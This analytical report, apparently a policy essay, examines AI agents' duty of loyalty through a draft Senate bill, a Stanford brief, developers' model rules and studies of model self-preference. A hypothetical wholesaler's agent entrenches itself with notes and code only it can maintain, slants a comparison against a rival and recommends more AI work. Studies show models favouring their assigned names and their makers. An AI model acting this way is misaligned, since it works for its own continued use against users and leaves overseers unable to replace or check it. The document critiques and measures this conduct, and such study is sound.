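The same line divides the four behaviours. When the wholesaler's agent compares itself with a rival or recommends more work for itself, its own position (or its vendor's) is clearly at stake, and a rule can identify the occasion. When it decides how to store exceptions or structure a program, it is more like the chief executive choosing track. Nothing about a file format shows whether choosing it was a conflict of interest or an ordinary engineering decision. Most lawyers would see tangled code as a failure of care, if anything.

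### The AI AGENT Act

The most direct attempt in the United States to write a duty of loyalty for AI agents is the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill sponsored by Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. Warner's office (2026) published a discussion draft for comment on 29 June. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill is not yet law, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending in committee and likely to change.

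Senator Warner's bill is mainly about online shopping and competition between platforms. Goodman (2026) says in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that it aims to stop large platforms from deploying "double agents", assistants that appear to work for the user but serve the platform at the user's expense. Users of a platform with more than 50 million American customers could choose a "custodial user agent" to act for them there. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

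The wholesaler's month-end close would mostly fall outside the bill, because it doesn't involve acting on such a platform. Its duties are still worth testing on the example, since they are among the few that anyone has drafted specifically for AI agents. In the discussion draft, an agent must not manage a user's online dealings, purchases, financial accounts, content or settings in any way that

- "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user";
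- will cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm; or
- goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the introduced bill lists corresponding duties to avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm and to follow the user's instructions and expectations.

The clause on reasonable expectations may be the most useful against an unmaintainable workflow, because it applies whether or not anyone gained. A firm that hires help with its books can reasonably expect to be able to read them afterwards. The draft also requires the agent to use the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. A prudent bookkeeper would not leave a year of supplier exceptions in a private shorthand, and a prudent programmer would not write the same tax rule in six places. But both clauses are broad standards, so an agent could not be sure in advance that it had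 met them, and two auditors might disagree.

The draft requires real-time records of an agent's actions on the user's behalf, and the user can ask to see these records. At the wholesaler, they would show when the agent created its notes and which pages it read before writing about the rival product. They need not include its reasons or the options it didn't choose. Goodman lists several conditions for the scheme to work, including that agents can understand a particular consumer's interests and that consumers can understand what their agents do. She thinks these conditions are not yet met.

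Another clause bars the agent from passing its authority to another company's AI system unless the user has expressly agreed. This would stop the wholesaler's agent from handing supplier payments to an outside agent without that agreement. It would not stop the agent from recommending that the controller hand them over, so the clause does not cover advice to give more work to AI.

None of these duties can be waived "by contract, by terms of service, or by any form of user consent". That is stricter than trust law, where informed beneficiaries can authorise a conflict. It protects people who accept terms without reading them, but it also prevents users from approving an arrangement they understand and want. The nearest thing to a conditional permission is certification. An independent body could certify that a provider meets the standards, and the provider would then be presumed to comply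 unless someone proved otherwise. The body could not earn most of its revenue from any single provider. However, certification covers the provider's general practices, so no disinterested person would review individual designs or recommendations.

*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, also promises that users will be able to change agents freely. The draft would give users an easy way to revoke an agent's authority and require platforms to admit competing agents on fair terms. These provisions would make it easier to bring in a new agent, but they don't require the old one to leave its working notes in a form its successor can use. The lack of usable notes would be the wholesaler's main problem.

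### What can benefit a piece of software

The draft defines a custodial user agent as "a software-based agent" and uses a separate term, "custodial user agent provider", for whoever operates or offers the software. The benefit clause mentions only the agent, so on a literal reading it might never apply. If a shopping agent buys an overpriced printer from the company that made the agent, the company gains, but it is hard to say what the software gains, since it has no money of its own.

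The drafters probably did not mean that. Elsewhere the draft lets "a custodial user agent" file a complaint with the FTC, which suggests that they sometimes used the term for the company as well. Warner's earlier ACCESS Act defined the corresponding agent as "an entity" authorised by the user. An entity can make money at a user's expense, so the idea of a benefit became unclear only once the agent was software.

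The obvious fix is to treat a benefit to the provider as self-dealing by the agent. Goodman reads the draft bill this way when she says that Amazon would have to make sure Alexa acted in the consumer's interests and not Amazon's. Davis Wright Tremaine says that the duties fall on agents "and, effectively, their providers". The draft requires providers to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance, and it attributes a pattern of violations to them. But those provisions only determine who is responsible for a violation and leave open whose benefit makes an act a violation. Unless Congress changed the wording, a provider could reasonably dispute in court whether its own benefit counts.

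The draft expressly allows providers to charge users a fee, so ordinary subscription income cannot be objectionable in itself. This complicates counting the provider's benefit, because a provider gains from every renewal, including those customers make because the product is excellent.

"Benefit" could instead be defined as anything that makes the software's continued use more likely, such as a longer contract, access to more accounts, or a file that no rival can read. This definition doesn't require the software to want anything, and the clause would then cover the wholesaler's notes. But good work also makes renewal more likely, so nearly everything a competent agent does would count as a benefit. Whether the clause applied would then depend on "detriment", which has to be measured against what the user would otherwise have had.

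Users cannot waive the clause, but it is not a bright-line rule, because someone has to assess the merits of the act to know whether the agent broke it. In this respect it is more lenient than *Keech v Sandford*, where the trustee lost his lease without any finding that the child was worse off. A bright-line version might forbid an agent to buy from its own provider at all. That would be easy to check, but it would also stop the agent from buying the provider's printer when it was the cheapest and best available.

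### Putting the duty on the company

In *Designing Loyalty*, a brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) avoid the problem by proposing that the companies that develop and deploy agents should be fiduciaries. Fiduciaries are people or firms that the law requires to put someone else's interests first. Software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages with, so they think a duty placed on it would be unenforceable.

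The brief argues that disclosing conflicts is not enough, because disclosure works only if customers have the time and skill to evaluate what they are told and can go elsewhere if they dislike it. A customer who uses an agent may never see the options it rejected. The brief gives the example of Amazon's "Buy for Me", which can buy goods from other retailers' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. This may be convenient for the shopper, but Amazon has an incentive to keep her in the app, collect data on what she buys from competitors, and steer her towards its advertising partners. The brief infers the risk from these incentives and doesn't present evidence that the feature steers anyone.

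Genasci Smith and colleagues propose four obligations, which combine several kinds of rule:

| Obligation | How someone would check it |
|---|---|
| Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions | Compare the disclosures with the company's contracts |
| Prevent agents from steering users to the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests | Assess whether the user was worse off |
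| Use data from the agent's work only to carry out instructions, unless the user gives informed consent | Trace the data and look for the consent |
| Get the user's agreement before certain high-stakes actions | Look for the agreement |

The data obligation and the high-stakes obligation each permit an action only if a condition is met. The brief compares the data obligation to the rule that a lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. Skipping the check is therefore a breach in itself. The obligation on steering matters most for an agent's continued use, and it is the one that requires a judgement about harm.

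It would cover a page that disparaged a rival product, if the page led the wholesaler to keep a worse one, and advice to buy more of the vendor's own agents. It less clearly covers advice to hand work to AI in general, because the company may have no stake in the product the customer chooses. The brief doesn't address workflows or code that only the agent can maintain, and its examples are purchases, where there is a seller to favour. The brief is also limited to consumers, starting with finance and healthcare, and to what an agent does with authority the user has delegated. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe the AI AGENT Act as still a draft in August, although Warner had introduced it in July. This doesn't affect their argument.

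The main objection to applying the duty of loyalty to AI agents is that it was made for a different kind of relationship. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an agency relationship arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that other's control. The law assumes that the agent might be tempted, and removes the temptation by taking away the profit. Software cannot agree in this sense, and it has no profit to take away. There are also more than two parties, since one system may be carrying out the wishes of the customer, the vendor and the developer at once. Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that the usual remedies for disloyal agents, including incentives and monitoring, may not work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret.

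Genasci Smith and colleagues accept much of this. They say the law treats software as its user's instrument. They also say courts are unlikely to extend ordinary agency law to developers and deployers, because the user lacks the required control over them. They therefore call agency law a "template" and ask Congress to create the duty by statute. They would model it on the 1974 law on employee pensions, which makes a firm a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions.

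This answers the point about motives fairly well, since companies can be tempted and have profits to lose. Lawmakers can also judge conduct by an objective standard, as Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin recommend for AI in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). An obligation to prevent steering applies even if the slant arose by accident in training. The problem of several parties is harder, because a developer that sells the same model to the wholesaler and to its competitors owes loyalty to all of them, and the brief doesn't explain how to divide that loyalty when their interests conflict.

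Enforcement would be difficult in any case. Users cannot see most breaches, and each one typically does them little harm, so few would sue, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out. They want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, but a company would have to notice an incident first, and entrenchment rarely causes an obvious one.

### What developers tell their models

Developers can also address the model directly, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude (January 2026) and OpenAI does in its Model Spec (December 2025 version). A customer cannot normally sue over a breach of either document, but both come closer than any statute to a rule that an agent could follow while it works.

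Anthropic's constitution says that Claude "should not actively optimize for engagement or reliance". It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, and gives the example of someone who wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. The wholesaler might well endorse relying on an agent for the close, but would be less likely to endorse being unable to stop using it. The test is sensible, but it depends on what the controller would think if she understood the arrangement, and the agent may be the only one who understands it.

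Under the constitution, Claude should consider legal, financial and reputational harm that its behaviour could cause Anthropic. Beyond that, it should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people, and should assess the company's products as candidly as anything else. This applies when a user asks Claude to compare itself with a rival, and it is unusually easy to check because a tester can swap the product names and see whether the assessment changes.

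The constitution also tells Claude not to pursue hidden agendas, and not to undermine its principals' ability to correct or shut down their AI systems. A passage more relevant to a monthly close says that because Claude works so quickly, it may need to take active steps to make its work "overseeable by humans". That passage is about safety and oversight rather than customers' freedom to leave, but readable notes and documented code would serve both. It is the closest the document comes to addressing workflows only the agent can maintain and code people cannot follow. It doesn't say how much documentation is enough, or whether "humans" includes the wholesaler's one programmer.

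OpenAI's Model Spec goes further in listing forbidden aims. Under the heading "No other objectives", it limits the assistant to goals that follow from its instructions. The assistant must not adopt goals such as self-preservation, evading shutdown, or "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". The rule would also exclude trying to keep a user on the site longer, unless a legitimate instruction called for it. A separate rule against having an agenda forbids steering users by omitting relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. The wholesaler's page of migration risks, with its single line about the rival's merits, fits that description. The Model Spec also discourages emotional reliance on the assistant, which is a real concern for people who treat it as a companion but has little bearing on accounting work.

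The OpenAI rule would forbid all four behaviours if an agent used them to pursue self-preservation as a goal. It would not forbid unreadable notes that came from a habit learned in training, because the agent would have no additional objective. Anthropic's ban on optimising for reliance has the same limit. Both rules depend on the agent's motive, which outsiders can rarely establish.

The Model Spec's wording leaves another gap. If the vendor that deploys the agent tells it to promote the premium plan, selling more follows from the agent's instructions and is no longer an extra objective. The rules against deceiving and manipulating users would still forbid the agent to lie about the rival. But the wholesaler would not know that the agent advising it had been told to promote the plan unless someone disclosed it.

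## Whose continued use counts: the running copy, the model, its maker or AI in general

OpenAI's rule against self-preservation presupposes that the assistant has a self to preserve. A railway's chief executive is clearly the same person from one board meeting to the next, but it is less clear what counts as an agent's self. The wholesaler's agent is a running program with its own notes. It uses a model that many other firms also use, and the company that made the model will probably release a better one before long. The agent's "own continued use" could therefore mean continued use of the running program, the model, the company's products or AI in general.

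### Five meanings of "its own"

The narrowest meaning is the running copy, the deployment at the wholesaler with its stored notes and settings. It ends when the wholesaler closes the account, even if the wholesaler opens another the next day. The model version, such as Claude Opus 4.7, continues for as long as anyone runs it. A broader meaning adds the maker's later models, and the next covers everything the maker sells, including the software around the model. The broadest is AI in general, which stays in use as long as any AI system does the close.

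Whether the incumbent is the running copy, the model, its maker or AI in general determines who counts as a replacement. The replacement-cost gap is what it costs the best replacement to take over and run a system, minus what it costs the incumbent to keep running it. A replacement has to come from outside the incumbent, so each broader definition of the incumbent rules out some candidates. The cheapest remaining candidate costs at least as much as before, so the gap stays the same or grows.

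Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent runs the close for £2,000 a year. In one version, it has written tangled code that any capable model can maintain but no person can. A fresh copy or the maker's next model would also cost £2,000, a rival's model £2,100, and the firm's own staff £30,000. In another version, the code is clear, but the vendor deletes the agent's notes on supplier exceptions when the account closes. Any other AI system, including a fresh copy, would have to relearn the exceptions and would cost £5,000, while staff would cost £9,000.

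| What counts as "itself" | Cheapest replacement | Gap with tangled code | Gap with deleted notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running copy | A fresh copy of the same model | £0 | £3,000 |
| The model version | The maker's next model | £0 | £3,000 |
| The maker's present and later models | A rival's model | £100 | £3,000 |
| The maker's products | A rival's model | £100 | £3,000 |
| AI in general | The firm's staff | £28,000 | £7,000 |

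The tangled code makes AI in general much harder to do without, but this agent is as easy to replace as before. The deleted notes protect the running copy from replacement even by its maker's next model, and the maker may not want that protection at all.

Advice can also help one level and harm another. If the agent recommends upgrading to its maker's new model, the maker keeps the customer, but the old version stops being used by that customer. If it recommends a rival's agent for supplier payments, AI in general gains work, but the maker loses a sale. A Google agent that recommended a Google spreadsheet instead of an AI workflow would favour its maker over AI in general.

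### Giving a model another's name

Experiments can test which of these levels, if any, models favour. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) describes 72 experiments on self-preference, a model's tendency to rate itself, its outputs or its maker above equivalent alternatives. The experiments covered eight models and used about 41,000 queries.

Most of the experiments used a word-association task. The model receives eight pleasant words, such as "love", and eight unpleasant ones, such as "agony", and writes one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. A model that writes its own name after every pleasant word and its rival's after every unpleasant one scores 100%, and a model that favors neither scores about 50%.

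On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98%. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, here the distance from 50% in standard deviations) ranged from 1.1 to 5.2, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Comparisons with human studies need some care, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time has a very small standard deviation, which greatly inflates d.

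The preference vanished when the researchers reached GPT-4o through the API, the connection programmers use. It scored 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini. Lehr and colleagues traced the difference to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. On the website, the prompt begins by identifying the model as ChatGPT. Without the prompt, GPT-4o didn't reliably identify itself, and when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0. The preference returned when the researchers added a sentence giving the model's real name.

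The researchers then gave models a rival's name instead. The table shows how strongly each model favoured its real name over the rival's, on the same scale.

| Model | Rival | Told its real name | Told the rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 90% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen | 64% | 6% |
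| Qwen3 VL 235B | Llama | 99% | 32% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Mistral | 96% | 61% |
| Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek | 91% | 39% |

The preference shifted toward the assigned name in every row, although for Gemini against GPT and for DeepSeek it only weakened and did not reverse. When GPT-4o was told that it was Kingo, an invented model from a fictitious company called Ramp AI, it gave nearly all the pleasant words to Kingo, even though it had no earlier opinion of Kingo to draw on.

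Preferences between companies also depended on which name the model was given. GPT-4o scored 98% for OpenAI over Google when told it was ChatGPT, and 10% when told it was Gemini. Preferences between chief executives were a partial exception. Gemini favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman about 95% of the time under either name, probably because of what it had learned about the two men in training.

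Word associations don't always carry over into decisions, so Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on three business questions. One was whether to hire a candidate who admired one AI model and thought another overrated. The others concerned security software and a hospital chatbot that ran on one model rather than its competitor. The models answered 11,520 queries on seven-point scales.

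In 20 of 24 comparisons, the rating was significantly higher for the option that matched the assigned name. The differences were small in absolute terms. When assigned the name ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the security software 5.74 if it ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini. When assigned the name Gemini, it rated the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. Across all the comparisons, a randomly chosen rating of the matching option was higher than one of the other option 65.6% of the time. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased barely changed this.

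### What the swap shows about a stable self

For these models, the "self" that benefited was largely whatever name the system prompt gave them. GPT-4o did not keep favouring GPT when it was given another name, as it would have if it had a lasting loyalty to its own model version. The deployer writes the system prompt, so if a vendor sells the same model to the wholesaler as "LedgerBot", the model might favour LedgerBot in its advice.

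Some of the preference did not depend on the assigned name. Lehr and colleagues ran a control experiment to rule out that merely mentioning a name makes a model favour it. When they told Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was not Gemini, it still favoured Gemini over GPT at rates of 77% to 87%. Of six comparisons, three significantly supported their account, one showed no clear difference, and two went the other way, though the effects were much weaker than in the main experiment.

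They also argue that the models weren't simply role-playing, because a role-playing model should have become even-handed when told to. This is not conclusive, since a model could play a ChatGPT that tries to be fair but still thinks well of itself.

The swap does not show that every model lacks a stable self. Lehr and colleagues did not test it on Claude, and they chose models without step-by-step reasoning because those were easier to mislead. When they asked four reasoning models to identify themselves, 314 of 320 answers named the right model family. All the models in the study are now at least a generation old.

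The experiments also don't show that a model would act to stay in use. The hospital chatbot question comes closest, but no model in the experiments had a role it could lose or a system to build. Lehr and colleagues say it remains an open question whether future models will favour their own operation.

### Models that grade their own work

The earlier paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models grading summaries rated their own above others that people considered equally good. Training models to be better or worse at recognising their own text raised or lowered this preference in proportion, which suggested that models favour a text because it is theirs.

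Self-preference also has more ordinary explanations. The model's answer may be better. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), much of the self-preference of stronger models reflects the superior quality of their output. Models may also favor familiar text, since Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that they give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Style also contributes. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

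In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested a further possibility, that models grade badly on questions they find hard. They took cases where a model's own answer was the worse one and measured how likely the model was to vote for it. They then replaced that answer with another model's equally poor one, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a 39.1% chance of voting for its own worse answers, 6.8 points higher than for other models' worse answers. On a reading test, the difference was negative. About half of the earlier results they re-examined remained statistically significant.

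Even the direction of the bias varies between models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models judge pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers, nine marked their own down, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most of all, and three were close to neutral.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separates a preference for one's own model from a preference for AI writing in general. He reanalysed data from Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, who had five models choose between a description written by a person and one written by a model. The descriptions were of products, scientific papers and films, and each of the five models served as both writer and chooser. Żatuchin fitted

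y(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + γ·[i = j] + error

Here y(i, j) is how often chooser j picked writer i's text over the person's, and μ is the overall average. The term a(i) is how attractive writer i's text is to all choosers, and b(j) is how much chooser j likes AI text in general. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is a model's extra preference for its own text.

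For products, models picked their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Over all three kinds of description, the own-model preference (γ) was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The shared preference was far larger, with all five models choosing GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The data cover only models from 2024 or earlier and are too imprecise to detect an own-model preference of two or three points. Żatuchin declares a business interest because his company sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands.

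A shared preference isn't necessarily a mistake. In the 2024 version of Laurito and colleagues' study, people also preferred GPT-4's paper abstracts to the human-written ones, by 167 choices to 88.

Labels have a clearer effect than authorship, as they did in the identity swap. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models each pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 and then grade one another's selections. No model wrote anything, so writing style could not affect the grades. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and left out two models whose ratings fell mostly on two neighbouring scores. When a prompt called a selection "your own" instead of another model's, its score rose by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whichever model had made it.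 All ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, gave higher scores under the "own" label.

Developers have begun to test their own models for this favouritism. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, puts the effect below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and reports more favouritism from the older Haiku 4.5. "Claude" names a whole family of models, so it refers to a broader self than the label "your own" does.

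### Loyalty to the maker

A customer has more reason to worry about a preference for the maker, because the maker has something to sell. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient towards their own company than towards the others. They found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. The xAI models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is impartial and 1 means that a model always defends its maker and always condemns everyone else.

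In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.7 read about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, then advised the user to keep the subscription. Finke and Casper picked this as an extreme case, and the advice may have been sound.

The researchers don't know whether companies intended this leniency, caused it by accident, or did neither. Training data is one possible cause, since a model may have learned more about its maker or read more of its maker's side of a dispute. A preference might also reflect a view of the company that other models share. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 gave a slightly higher probability that today's kind of AI would reach human-level general intelligence by 2035 when the post it was assessing tagged Anthropic. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to give a lower probability when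 the post tagged Google. A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that Gemini reproduced most of Claude's shift on Anthropic in a related test, although it has no stake in Anthropic.

The software around a model can affect which company's models an agent chooses more than the model itself does. *The Quiet Bundling*, a blog post, describes experiments in which coding agents had to add an AI feature to a program and choose which company's models to call. Claude Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic more than 80% of the time when it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, but 22% of the time through the plain API. When the prompt described OpenAI's option as better, it chose Anthropic 88% of the time in Claude Code and 16% through the API.

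The blog post attributes the difference to Claude Code's built-in instructions, which include a guide to Anthropic's own API. The agent may simply have used the API it had instructions for. Whatever the reason, the customer pays Anthropic each time the program runs. An auditor who tested only the model would have missed this, so auditors should test the product.

### Whether favouring AI in general is self-dealing

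Models also favour AI as a field. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found this bias in advice on careers, investments and other subjects. It is less clearly self-dealing than a model's bias towards its maker's products.

The case against calling it self-dealing is that nobody in particular gains. If the wholesaler's agent recommends AI for supplier payments and the firm buys it from a rival, neither the agent nor its maker earns anything. Courts generally look for a gain that the accused party did not share with others. In *Sinclair Oil v Levien* (1971), the Delaware Supreme Court found no self-dealing when a parent company made its subsidiary pay large dividends, because the minority shareholders received their share too. An accountant who thinks every firm needs more accountants may be biased, but she hasn't breached a duty of loyalty. On this view,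 an agent that favours AI is making an error of judgement, which should be remedied with better advice.

One argument for calling it self-dealing is that the agent is likely to get the next task because it already knows the wholesaler's books, just as the accountant would be if her client took her advice. The agent's maker also gains from a growing market, even if it loses some individual sales. The comparison with *Sinclair* is imperfect, because the minority shareholders received part of the dividends, whereas the wholesaler gets no share of what AI companies earn.

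Who can check an AI's advice also depends on whose use the advice favours. Company law lets directors with no stake in a deal approve it. Similarly, a rival's model can check the advice if the bias favours one maker. But if every model has the same bias, as Żatuchin found for product descriptions, a second AI opinion would probably agree with the first and look like independent confirmation.

The argument against counting a preference for AI in general as self-dealing is stronger where the agent and its maker have no realistic prospect of getting the work. If neither gains, the term would cover any adviser's enthusiasm for its own kind. Where they are likely candidates, the ordinary rule about conflicts of interest already applies, without treating all AI systems as one self. The advice is still hard to check in both cases. The obvious remedy is to ask a person, but at the wholesaler, the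 bookkeeper who used to do the close knows the most about it and also has a stake in the answer.

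## Workflows that only the agent can maintain

The bookkeeper's stake in the answer matters less if the wholesaler switches the agent off for a month and asks her to close the accounts without it, instead of asking whether she could. If she succeeds, the firm can stop using the agent. If she can't, the firm needs to find out how much work it would take before she or anyone else could.

The replacement-cost gap puts a number on this. For a process such as the monthly close,

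gap = T + n·(r − m)

where T is the number of hours the best replacement needs to take the process over, r is the hours a year it then needs to run it, m is the hours a year the incumbent needs, and n is the number of years left. An hour of a bookkeeper's time and an hour of an agent's cost different amounts, so a real calculation would use money. Work on a process is agent-specific if it widens this gap, much as manager-specific investment widens the gap between a chief executive and the next best candidate.

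### Two designs over three years

In this hypothetical example, the agent can automate the monthly accounting close in two ways. Design A is a scheduled program with a written checklist. Design B depends on the agent's notes and judgement each month, and is slightly cheaper to run as long as the agent stays in use.

| Hours | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Building it | 100 | 100 |
| Each year under the incumbent | 10 | 8 |
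| Takeover by a replacement | 10 | 60 |
| Each year under the replacement | 20 | 40 |
| Three years, no replacement | 130 | 124 |
| Three years, replacement after year one | 160 | 248 |
| Gap after year one | 30 | 124 |

If p is the chance that the firm replaces the agent after the first year, the expected number of hours is 130 + 30p for A and 124 + 124p for B. The two are equal when p = 6/94, so B is the better choice only if the chance of replacement is below about 6%. Extending the example to ten years raises the threshold only to about 8%.

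An agent that plans as if it will always be there sets p to zero and picks B. It can do this without wanting to stay, and it would pick B even for a firm that had already decided to stop using the agent. A human contractor who never considers that another contractor will take over makes the same mistake.

A model version is almost certain to be replaced within three years. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affected Tursio, which built its business search tool on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k in 2023. In June 2024, OpenAI announced that it would shut that model down a year later. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, and OpenAI then gave three months' notice that it would shut that model down too. Moving to the same maker's next model should usually take far less than B's 60 hours, but a firm that renews its subscription every year would also be rash to put its chance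 of changing vendor below 6%.

Choosing B also makes later replacement less likely. Once B is running, leaving would take the firm 124 hours, and the vendor could raise its price by almost the value of those hours before leaving would save the firm money. The wholesaler still being with the same vendor three years later therefore wouldn't show that B was the right design.

The gap is limited because a replacement can always start from scratch. A replacement that worked as fast as the incumbent could rebuild A in 100 hours and run it for two years in 20, for a total of 120 hours, compared with the 140 it would spend on B. The example therefore assumes a slower replacement, such as the firm's own programmer. As it becomes cheaper to have agents rebuild software, the limit falls for any firm willing to use another agent. But whoever rebuilds the close still needs to know details such as which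 suppliers bill in euros.

### Notes, habits and tuned instructions

Much of that knowledge is in the agent's memory. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested what happens to an agent's memory when a different model takes over. Goyal and Ray scripted 48 work histories using random codes, so that no model could guess the answers, and asked 160 questions about each. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, stored every history both as free-form notes and as records with fixed fields. Each model then answered from its own store and from the other's.

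| Store | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes written by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Fixed fields filled in by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed fields filled in by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| Full transcript | 71% | 91% |

Goyal and Ray compare how a model does with inherited notes and with its own. Qwen did 13.3 points worse with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama did 9.9 points better with Qwen's. The replacement-cost gap instead compares the new model with the old one on the same notes, and it was small. Qwen did 3.7 points worse than Llama on Llama's notes, and the two were level on Qwen's.

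So the notes show little sign of a private shorthand. Llama simply left things out, and Goyal and Ray trace about 80% of the notes' overall shortfall to the writing stage. The omissions still hurt a firm that wants to change models, because Qwen is much better at reading a full transcript but lost that advantage when it worked from Llama's notes.

Missing facts are also hard to restore. When a model rewrote inherited notes without the original transcript, none of the 48 histories recovered to 90% of the level the new model reached with its own notes. With the transcript, Qwen reached that threshold for 34 of the 48, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama reached it for none, because it ran out of output space every time. This gives the wholesaler a reason to keep the emails and invoices the agent used to make its notes.

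Both models were small by present standards, and Goyal and Ray designed the fixed fields to fit the kinds of event in their histories. A real supplier file is messier. Fixed fields can hold "bills in euros", but they have no obvious place for the fact that one supplier's credit notes are always wrong in December.

Steps that the agent never wrote down are worse than bad notes. Suppose the bank's file lists some card payments twice, and the agent deletes the duplicates every month before it starts matching. Nobody asked it to, and the checklist doesn't mention it, so a replacement finds out when the totals are wrong. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes agents facing the same problem. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI built a software product entirely from code written by the company's Codex agents, and found that knowledge in chat threads or people's heads was useless to an agent that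 couldn't read it. The team therefore wrote its decisions down in the project's files. An agent can likewise record the steps it has added for whoever takes over its work.

Instructions can also fit one model better than others. Tursio's old instructions passed all of its tests on GPT-4-32k, but 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. For example, GPT-4.1 often failed to sort results by date when a user asked about a trend "over time", because it followed instructions more literally. After Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the instructions, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

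A loss of two or three points seems fairly typical when a prompt tuned for one model is moved to another, but the results vary a lot. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which swapped tuned instructions among 11 models, the average effect on the receiving model's accuracy was −1.4%. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that 31 of 49 such swaps helped and 16 hurt. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts usually worked on other models too, although in one setting the prompt from one Qwen model failed on all five other models. A firm that changes models should expect to make small repairs to its prompts, but should also test whether they need larger ones.

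### Building a part instead of using a standard one

An agent can also make a workflow harder for others to maintain by writing its own component where a standard product would do. Any programmer can look up how the standard product works, but a custom component has only the documentation the agent left.

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, looked at how often this happens. They gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", in four new software projects, and ran the agent with three Claude models. The requests covered 20 categories of tool and never named a product. They identified a main choice in 2,073 of the responses.

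Custom code appeared in 12 of the 20 categories and made up 252 of the choices, or 12%. It had a clear lead in only two categories. The agent built its own feature flags, the switches that turn a function on for some users and off for others, 69% of the time, and its own authentication 48% of the time. Custom code also came first for features that update a page in real time, but with only 21% of a widely split set of choices. Ong and Vikati summarize this as "agents build, not buy", which overstates the result, since 88% of the choices were existing tools. In some categories the agent almost always chose the same tool, such as GitHub Actions for automated testing and deployment (94%) and Stripe for payments (91%).

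The true share of custom code is probably a little lower. Claude Code itself sorted the responses. Ong and Vikati checked 50 that it had labelled custom, and about 80% were clearly built from scratch.

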